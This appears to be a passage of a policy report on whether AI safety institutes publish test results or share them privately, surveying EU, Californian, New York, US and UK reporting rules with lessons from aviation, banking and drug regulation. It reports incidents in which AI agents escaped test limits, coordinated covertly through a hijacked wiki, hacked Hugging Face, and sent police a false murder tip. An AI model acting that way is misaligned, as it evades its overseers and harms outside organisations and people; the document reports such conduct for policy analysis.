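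Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. The Associated Press doesn't report a case of this happening, and US CAISI still updated the Kimi K3 post on 12 August and published NIST's draft guidance on uplift in November.

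## What must developers publish by law, and what may they report in confidence?

US CAISI could stop publishing test results in 2026 because it had no legal duty to publish them. Developers have less choice, because the European Union and California both require them to publish some information about the risks of their most capable models, and New York will from January 2027. Under the same laws, developers give the more sensitive material to an authority in confidence. The US government has also told developers to report incidents, but has not yet made this a legal duty. Britain has no equivalent rules.

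The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these duties from voluntary information sharing between institutes and developers, which is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust. An incident report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after a specific event. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so could trigger a reporting duty. Its members would benefit from narrow duties, but the warning is plausible, since a company has less to fear from telling UK AISI about a flaw than from telling a regulator that can fine it.

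The main duties as of early December 2026 are below.

| Rule | What the developer owes | Who receives it | Deadline | Public? | Can the recipient send it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Full risk report on a model | AI Office | Before release, with limited leeway | No | To foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the risk report and safety framework | The public | None set | Yes, but only where needed to deal with the risks | Already public |
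| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident report | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | Same as the full risk report |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The public | Framework reviewed yearly; report due by release | Yes, with redactions | Already public |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | State emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Only anonymised, combined information | The law lists only American recipients |
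| California's SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | State emergency office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No | No stated power |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | The public | In force from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Already public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident report | New state AI office | 72 hours | Not routinely | No clear power |
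| White House accord (voluntary) | Audits of safety controls | Committee of the company's own board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No known commitment | Not addressed |
| US task force's demand | Notice of incidents | US government | "Immediately" | No known commitment | Not addressed |
| Britain | Nothing | None | None | No | Nothing to send |

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*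 (2025). It can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The details are in a voluntary code of practice, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, while Meta refused in 2025.

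The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to prepare a Model Report for the AI Office before putting a new model on the European market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that outsiders can interpret the scores.

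The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of AI in that work. METR's redacted report on Anthropic covered similar topics. The AI Office may therefore receive an outline of the kind of information Anthropic refused to show British MPs.

Model Reports could also pass findings from one institute to another. The developer must include any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If UK AISI counts as such an evaluator, the AI Office could learn the institute's findings from the developer without any exchange between the two bodies.

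The public gets much less information. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't need to publish a Model Report summary if the model is similar to, or safer than, a reference model that already meets the code's safety criteria. Each signatory first judges for itself what is necessary, and the code sets no deadline for publication.

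The code does give some outside evaluators a right that METR lacked when it studied Anthropic's internal data. After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Signatories can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

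The code sets four deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

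#### The first cases

Four security researchers discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over a German wiki for software developers and used it as a noticeboard. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, the agents stored results there and left links, answers and hints for later agents. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay, or only after the researchers had found it. Publishing the date would have answered this without helping anyone misuse a model.

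The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered developers' security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had stayed out of the AI Office's informal compliance talks and had not published detailed summaries of their training data, one of the few things the Act itself requires developers to publish.

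The Commission hasn't officially named the recipients of the first set of requests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests were about incidents in which the companies' agents had got out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

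Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as a test of this question. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts models still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If the lawyers are right, a developer might not have to report a dangerous escape during testing to the AI Office.

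The AI Office can question developers, get access to a model and test it, and in serious cases ask the developer to withdraw it. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission protects confidential information. But the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", as WSGR notes. Problems the two sides settle at that stage may never become public.

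### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

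By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved in them. This requirement could have shortened the confusion over Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a company can describe the extent of outside testing without naming UK AISI or saying when the institute received the model. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it, so a pre-deployment test by an institute doesn't itself require a public report.

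A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

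Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If a company never releases a model, these summaries may be the only regular account of its risks that anyone outside the company receives. The office has to limit access to staff who need to know, and California's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries.

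It doesn't apply to incident reports either. The emergency office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The law doesn't mention foreign governments. A report could presumably reach US CAISI through the federal government, and then UK AISI, but only if someone chose to send it on at each step.

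#### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by theft of a model's weights or other unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

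The law may not cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. In July, OpenAI's agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face. Axios reported that state laws don't cover the incident. No one is known to have been hurt, which seems to rule out the first and third categories, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The deception category is arguable. Secretly using a message board could count as deceiving the developer, but OpenAI could reply that the break-in didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious warning sign could therefore go unreported in California because nobody had yet been injured.

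The Frontier Model Forum, however, argues that broad or vague definitions make important reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that near misses are better shared voluntarily. That approach works only if companies do share them, which the law doesn't ensure.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to more closely resemble California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish an annual report. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

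The incident reports are unlikely to become public in full, because even New York's ordinary freedom-of-information law lets the state withhold trade secrets and some information that would endanger people or computer systems.

### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws in December 2025. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* reports that he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the "onerous" ones. The Federal Communications Commission was also to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. But the order didn't repeal any state laws, and developers still had to comply with them, as Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* points out.

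Replacing the state laws with a single national rule would normally take an act of Congress. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). At about the same time, two members of Congress, one from each party, were circulating a draft federal AI law. Axios reported that by September Congress still hadn't passed a law defining an AI incident or explaining how to report one.

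If the federal government creates an incident-reporting standard at least roughly as strict as SB 53's, the law lets the emergency office allow developers to follow it instead. Incident reports could then go to a federal body with closer links to US CAISI instead of a state office.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure problems get fixed.

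The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Under it, an auditor could find a serious flaw, report it properly and never tell anyone outside the company. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, suggested that government officials could still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He was describing a possible role for audits, so it isn't clear that officials have a right to see the reports.

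The companies and the administration agreed on a timetable on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. The public will probably see only the December announcement, which will describe a process rather than an auditor's findings. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the board committee's review, so the committee may have few findings to discuss at its first meeting.

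### The task force's demand for incident reports

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The task force reports to him and his chief of staff, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. On 9 October, the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, added that immediate disclosure was "not optional".

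Anthropic had just disclosed several incidents. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes one in which a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, then briefed the White House, notified the agencies concerned and, on 9 October, published an account that didn't name them. Anthropic's models had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

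The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable. Most of it came before Anthropic noticed what its model had done. Reporting deadlines in the EU and California start only when a company knows about an incident, so they don't prevent this kind of delay. Prompt reporting also depends on developers monitoring their tests well enough to notice incidents.

Despite the firm language, the duty seems to have no specific legal basis yet. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October. Two days later, the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting. A company might comply anyway to avoid trouble with an administration that had switched off Anthropic's best models in June.

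Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build the reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The 120 days run from the first meeting, so they end in mid-February 2027. None of the accounts of the plan mentions publishing the reports or sending them to allies. It is also unclear how the system will fit with the voluntary incident practices that US CAISI and two other agencies published in October.

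### Britain

Britain has no law that specifically requires frontier developers to publish risk assessments or report AI incidents. General laws can apply, for example if an incident exposes personal data. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later ministers were still considering their options.

After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, then chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements existed, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September the minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This leaves open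 both a reporting duty and keeping the voluntary system. Narayan's letter doesn't mention a bill or a date.

British readers still benefit from the foreign laws, because anyone can read a framework on a company's website. But a confidential incident report filed in Brussels or California doesn't automatically reach UK AISI, which has to hear about the incident from the developer or from an authority willing and able to share it.

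Canada has begun a public consultation on tracking serious AI incidents. The Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* asks whether further action is needed and says the government hasn't decided the outcome.

### Do any of these rules require an institute to publish?

None of these laws requires UK AISI, US CAISI or the Canadian institute to publish anything. The AI Office is a partial exception because it is part of the European Commission, which must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These models fall under the strictest rules. The Commission has no general duty to publish Model Reports, incident reports or the results of its own evaluations.

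In the United States, the duties to publish fall on state offices that don't test models. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. If only one or two companies report an incident in a year, the office may have to leave out most of the detail to avoid identifying them.

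## Can private sharing replace public reporting?

No law requires UK AISI or US CAISI to publish their findings, and when they don't, private sharing has to serve every purpose that public reporting would have served. It serves some of them well. For example, a developer can fix a jailbreak that the public never hears about. Whether it can serve the others depends on how companies, attackers and officials behave. AI testing is too new to have produced much evidence on this, but aviation, banking and medicine have decades of it.

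### Do companies tell more when it stays private?

A developer with no legal duty to give an institute information may stop doing so if the institute shares it too freely. The institute might not notice, because it can't ask for information it doesn't know exists. Thurnherr makes this argument about sharing with allies, and it probably applies even more to publication.

Developers seem willing to share sensitive information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* reports that the forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to break into their models, and dangerous capabilities. These firms compete with one another, so the agreement is some evidence of that willingness, although it doesn't show how much they share.

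Danish aviation is a better test because the rules there changed twice. Pilots used to report minor safety problems to the Civil Aviation Administration voluntarily. In 1997 freedom-of-information law forced the agency to reveal what the reports contained. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the agency supplementary information. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen 2007), the agency received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

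In 2001, Denmark's parliament made reporting compulsory, made it illegal to disclose a report, and barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. The Danish paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003) says that reports of flight problems rose by more than 75%. The agency received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About a quarter concerned air traffic control, including many problems of a type that nobody had reported before. The European Commission (2020) also found more and better reports five years after similar EU-wide rules took effect.

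The Danish figures come from the agency that ran the scheme, and there is no comparison country. Three things changed at once in 2001, so the figures can't show how much of the increase was due to confidentiality. The fall in 1998 is better evidence, because it followed the exposure of the reports and Christensen mentions no other change. But the Flight Safety Foundation says confidentiality may matter less than organisations assume. People also stop cooperating if nobody responds to their concerns, so one major airline made its managers answer each concern by the end of the shift.

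The Danish agency also kept less secret than the AI institutes do. It protected individual reports but published an anonymised summary every year, and from 2004 it added its own analysis and a description of its response. When the reports showed that planes were straying onto runways, and that most were private planes at a single airport with a complicated layout, the agency ran a campaign about the problem. Reported cases in private flying peaked at 52 in 2003 and fell to 9 in 2006.

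This applies only partly to AI. A summary of thousands of reports hides which pilot made a mistake, but so few companies develop frontier models that readers may guess which one a report is about. Developers also get free testing from the institutes, which gives them a reason to cooperate that most pilots don't have. The aviation evidence supports keeping a developer's raw incident reports confidential, but not the overall results, because Denmark published those and still received about 3,700 reports a year.

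### Does publication help attackers?

In their 2012 paper *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to study software flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000. But secrecy hadn't kept people safe either, since the attacks had typically been going on for 312 days before disclosure.

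Publishing a flaw also pressures the company that can fix it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

How far this applies to AI depends on who runs the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix a jailbreak for everyone at once, but downloaded copies may stay vulnerable, much like computers whose owners never install updates.

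In their December statement on cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods but wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". People can trust a system on that basis only if they learn how the attempts went. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to withhold instructions, and sometimes to delay publication, but not to withhold a harmless result or the number of tests.

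### What do governments do with what they know?

A cyber agency can use the log of a simulated attack on a power company to decide which networks to protect first, but an ordinary reader can't do much with it. The White House has defended the secrecy of its model reviews partly on security grounds. It argues that some aspects of the tests legitimately need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

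This is a strong argument for giving governments the details. But private companies do much of the work of defence, so officials eventually have to tell them something. In April 2026, Britain warned businesses about Mythos Preview in a public letter. Officials may also know about a problem and fail to act on it.

American bank supervisors, for example, know far more about a bank than its customers do, and they keep most of their findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them in time. Publishing the findings earlier might have caused customers to withdraw their money sooner, which is one reason supervisors keep such findings secret.

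The Fed does publish one kind of finding for each bank, the results of its stress tests. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The Fed first published results in May 2009, during a financial crisis, and told 10 of the 19 banks it had tested to raise a total of about $75 billion. No panic followed, but the government had also promised to supply capital to banks that couldn't raise it from investors. A country that published similar results without such a promise might fare worse.

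Economists have studied what investors learned from these results. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, 2014) compared banks' share prices around the 2009 announcements. It found that investors had mostly worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner, 2017) included later rounds of tests. It found unusually large price movements and heavy trading when the Fed published results, especially for riskier banks, and no evidence that publication had discouraged private analysts from doing their own research.

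So publication told outsiders something new even about banks that many professional analysts already followed. Frontier models get less outside scrutiny, at least before release, so outsiders might learn more from official results on them. The Fed also showed that a tester can publish results without publishing the whole test. For years it withheld the full details of the models behind its test so that banks couldn't tailor their investments to pass. AI evaluators withhold their questions for much the same reason.

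Publishing AI findings differs from publishing estimates of bank losses in two important ways. Some AI findings are dangerous in themselves, whereas an estimate of a bank's losses would not help someone commit a robbery. The Fed can also order a weak bank to hold more capital, but neither UK AISI nor US CAISI can order a developer to do anything. It is unclear whether this lack of authority strengthens or weakens the case for publication. Publishing gives an institute some influence over a developer that it would otherwise lack, but the developer can retaliate by refusing the institute access to its next model.

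### Can confidential access check what companies only assert?

Readers of a developer's published report mostly have to trust the developer's account of its own tests. An evaluator with confidential access can ask for the raw data, interview staff and look for what the report left out. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 was based on this idea, although Anthropic then removed much of the evidence from the public version.

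A more encouraging example is the letter that UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to the prime minister in November. According to a summary by the business outlet Inc. Russia, it drew on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations as well as the institute's own tests. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was managing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

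Private sharing and public reporting worked together here, because outsiders couldn't have collected these figures themselves but could read them once the prime minister had the letter published. Access to a company's figures doesn't mean anyone has checked them, though, and the directors acknowledge that many rest on the developers' internal estimates.

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that a bill in the US House of Representatives would let American evaluators request a developer's estimates of how much work its AI does without human review, and the methods behind those estimates. Taking part in the tests would still be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out.

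Confidential access will matter more if companies keep their best models to themselves. UK AISI's directors warn that developers increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Outsiders can't test these models, so without an evaluator that has confidential access, they have to rely on what the developer says.

### Would an institute embarrass a company it depends on?

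Some critics think an institute's dependence on developers makes it less willing to criticise them. Araujo and colleagues describe the first institutes' relationship with industry as close and productive, but report concerns that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. A developer may withhold its next model from an institute that publishes a damning report. Staff know this, so they could soften their findings without being ordered to.

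This dependence may also influence a government's policy. In September 2026, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration, supported by more than 20 countries, that called for mandatory pre-release testing. Darren Jones, who had recently been a cabinet minister, said the country's special access to American models through UK AISI was "partly why" the government would want to stay in step with the United States. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that Jones wanted Britain to sign anyway. His account is one politician's view of the government's motives.

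US CAISI's staff also report informally to the White House, which has its own relationships with developers.

UK AISI's defenders can point to its statement that it has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested. The statement reflects poorly on the industry but doesn't name any company, so it is weak evidence that the institute would criticize one by name.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much an evaluator's incentives can matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit,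 and the factories also polluted less.

The institutes don't take fees from developers, so their incentives are much better than those of the Gujarat auditors under the old system. But a developer can still decide whether to keep working with them. The experiment suggests that a right of access and having someone else recheck part of an institute's work would both help.

### Who can't act on what they don't know?

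A parliament has to hear of a risk before it can legislate about it, and a court can rule only on disputes that someone brings. Ten members of the US House raised a similar concern in September 2026, after several incidents with AI agents. They wrote in a letter that the country couldn't rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. OpenAI itself didn't know for about a week that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

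Protect Democracy could sue over the White House's testing framework only because officials had said it existed. Similarly, a customer, such as a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils, can't ask about a failed test if nobody has said there was one.

Many countries are in the same position as that school. Even Britain's early access to American models was in doubt in September, and most countries have never had it. Published reports may be their governments' only independent source of information about a model their citizens use.

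Governments can brief MPs, important customers and allies confidentially, but then someone has to predict who will need the information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill while approaching Washington, and 92 people died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same hill after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

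The crash led to America's first national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and puts many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. A pilot can therefore learn from a mistake at another airline even if neither airline thought to contact the other.

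### How can true reports mislead?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute completes 100 evaluations and 25 of them reveal a serious flaw. It publishes 60% of the results that show no serious flaw but only 20% of those that do, perhaps because the latter take longer to clear with the developer.

| Result | Evaluations | Share published | Published reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious flaw | 75 | 60% | 45 |
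| Serious flaw | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Readers see 50 reports, five of which describe a serious flaw. They would reasonably conclude that about 10% of evaluations find one, when the true figure is 25%. Every report is accurate, and the institute may have had a good reason for each decision about what to publish.

Readers could correct the error if they knew that a clean result was three times as likely to be published as a flawed one, but institutes don't publish this ratio. The published reports contain 5 flawed results and 45 clean ones, so the odds of a flaw are 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%.

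Something similar happened with antidepressants. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, a 2008 paper by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared medical journals with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Researchers and companies had published all but one of the positive trials. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive, and reported three accurately. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, compared with 51% in the FDA's reviews.

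Drug companies had products to sell, so the bias was probably stronger than it would be in a government institute. The case still shows a risk of keeping knowledge private, because the regulator had better information than the doctors prescribing the drugs. Turner and colleagues could reveal the gap only because outsiders could read the FDA's reviews.

### What medicines regulators share and publish

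The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have exchanged confidential information about medicines since 2003. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020), Mwango Kashoki and colleagues compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications. The agencies agreed on whether to approve a drug in more than 90% of cases. Most disagreements arose because the agencies reached different conclusions about how well the drug worked, sometimes from the same data.

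The study can't show that the exchange caused the agreement, because it has no comparison group of agencies that didn't share information, and the agencies were judging much the same evidence by similar standards. But the study suggests that close private cooperation between two regulators can leave room for independent judgement, which is reassuring for UK AISI and US CAISI.

The drug regulators' arrangement is much weaker evidence that private sharing can replace publication, because both agencies also publish the reasons for their approvals. Both can demand data before they allow a drug to be sold. The AI institutes share information privately too, but they lack these legal powers and publish much less.

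Outsiders have sometimes used public trial results to warn about a drug's risks before a regulator did. In 2006 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline gave the FDA an analysis of 42 trials, which suggested that its diabetes drug Avandia increased the risk of heart problems. The FDA was still considering the question in May 2007 when two outside researchers, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, published their own analysis. They relied heavily on results the company had posted online after a legal settlement, and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%.

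The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, and European regulators suspended its sale. Three years later the FDA lifted most of its restrictions after experts re-examined a large trial and didn't find the increased risk. So the outsiders may have been wrong, or at least overstated the danger. Other researchers could find this out partly because the argument was public, which also let doctors follow it as it happened. The Canadian institute's essay for the Network gives the same reason for openness in AI evaluation, that researchers with more information can find flaws in a test and improve it.

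An AI institute is at least as likely to make mistakes as a medicines regulator, because its methods are much newer. Institutes can catch some of one another's errors privately, as they did with Singapore's maths score in the Network's pilot. They are less likely to catch an error they all share, such as relying on a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Proposals for combining the two

Most practical proposals keep the private channel and add some public disclosure. The smallest step is for an institute to announce that a test took place. PauseAI's signatories asked Google for something like this after the confusion over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's Project Zero security team already does it for ordinary software. Since July 2025, about a week after reporting a flaw to a company, the team has announced which product is affected and when it plans to publish the details.

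An institute could list each model it tested, with the date and subject of the test, and later add either the result or a reason for withholding it. Even a list without results can reveal, for example, that a company has a new model nearly ready, so the institute might have to wait until the launch to list that model. For models that a company never releases, the institute could publish only a yearly total.

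A list of tests would show which results were missing but wouldn't make anyone publish them. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register within a year. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results* (DeVito and colleagues, 2020) checked 4,209 of these trials. Sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of them and at all for 64%, and the government had not fined anyone.

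A second proposal is to set a publication date in advance. Google's Project Zero normally gives a company 90 days to fix a software flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the company has fixed it. By mid-2019, companies had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws. The threat of publication works because Project Zero's researchers don't need the companies' permission to look for flaws. An institute that relies on voluntary access would find it harder to publish over a developer's objections, so it should agree on the date before the test, when neither side knows the result.

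The institute could extend the delay for problems that take years to repair, such as the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, as long as it announced the extension and someone outside the institute approved it.

An institute could also publish a summary and put the sensitive evidence in a confidential annex for allies, developers and cleared experts. The summary might leave out the most awkward findings, though, and the public couldn't tell. Britain has dealt with a similar problem in its terrorism laws by appointing an independent reviewer, who can read secret material and publishes reports on how the laws are working. A similar reviewer could read UK AISI's annexes and state publicly whether the summaries were fair.

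Legislators could see the unredacted version too, as Liam Byrne's committee has asked to do with METR's report. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already lets a small group of MPs and peers examine secret intelligence. But the committee has to send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them, and the prime minister can remove material that would harm the intelligence agencies' work. It sent its report on Russian interference to Downing Street in October 2019, and the public didn't see it until July 2020, after a general election.

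Confidential access can also leave legislators unable to explain what worries them. In May 2011 Ron Wyden, a US senator on the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law. He couldn't give the details, which the public learned two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks. Legislators who read an institute's secret findings would therefore need advance permission to say at least whether the public version was misleading.

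In his call on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham included several of these ideas without choosing between them. 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails, including independent checks on developers and one that "governments and the public are told about the risks", with developers being open and quick to report incidents. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to the principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, though he accepted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit that November, The Straits Times reported.

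The guardrail on openness covers both governments and the public, but doesn't specify whether they should be told the same things. It also sets higher expectations for developers than for institutes. Burnham didn't commit UK AISI to publishing its test results, or even a list of its tests. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and its directors have promised drafts of voluntary industry standards that cover openness about automated AI research. Britain could apply a standard of openness to its own institute without waiting for the other countries to agree.
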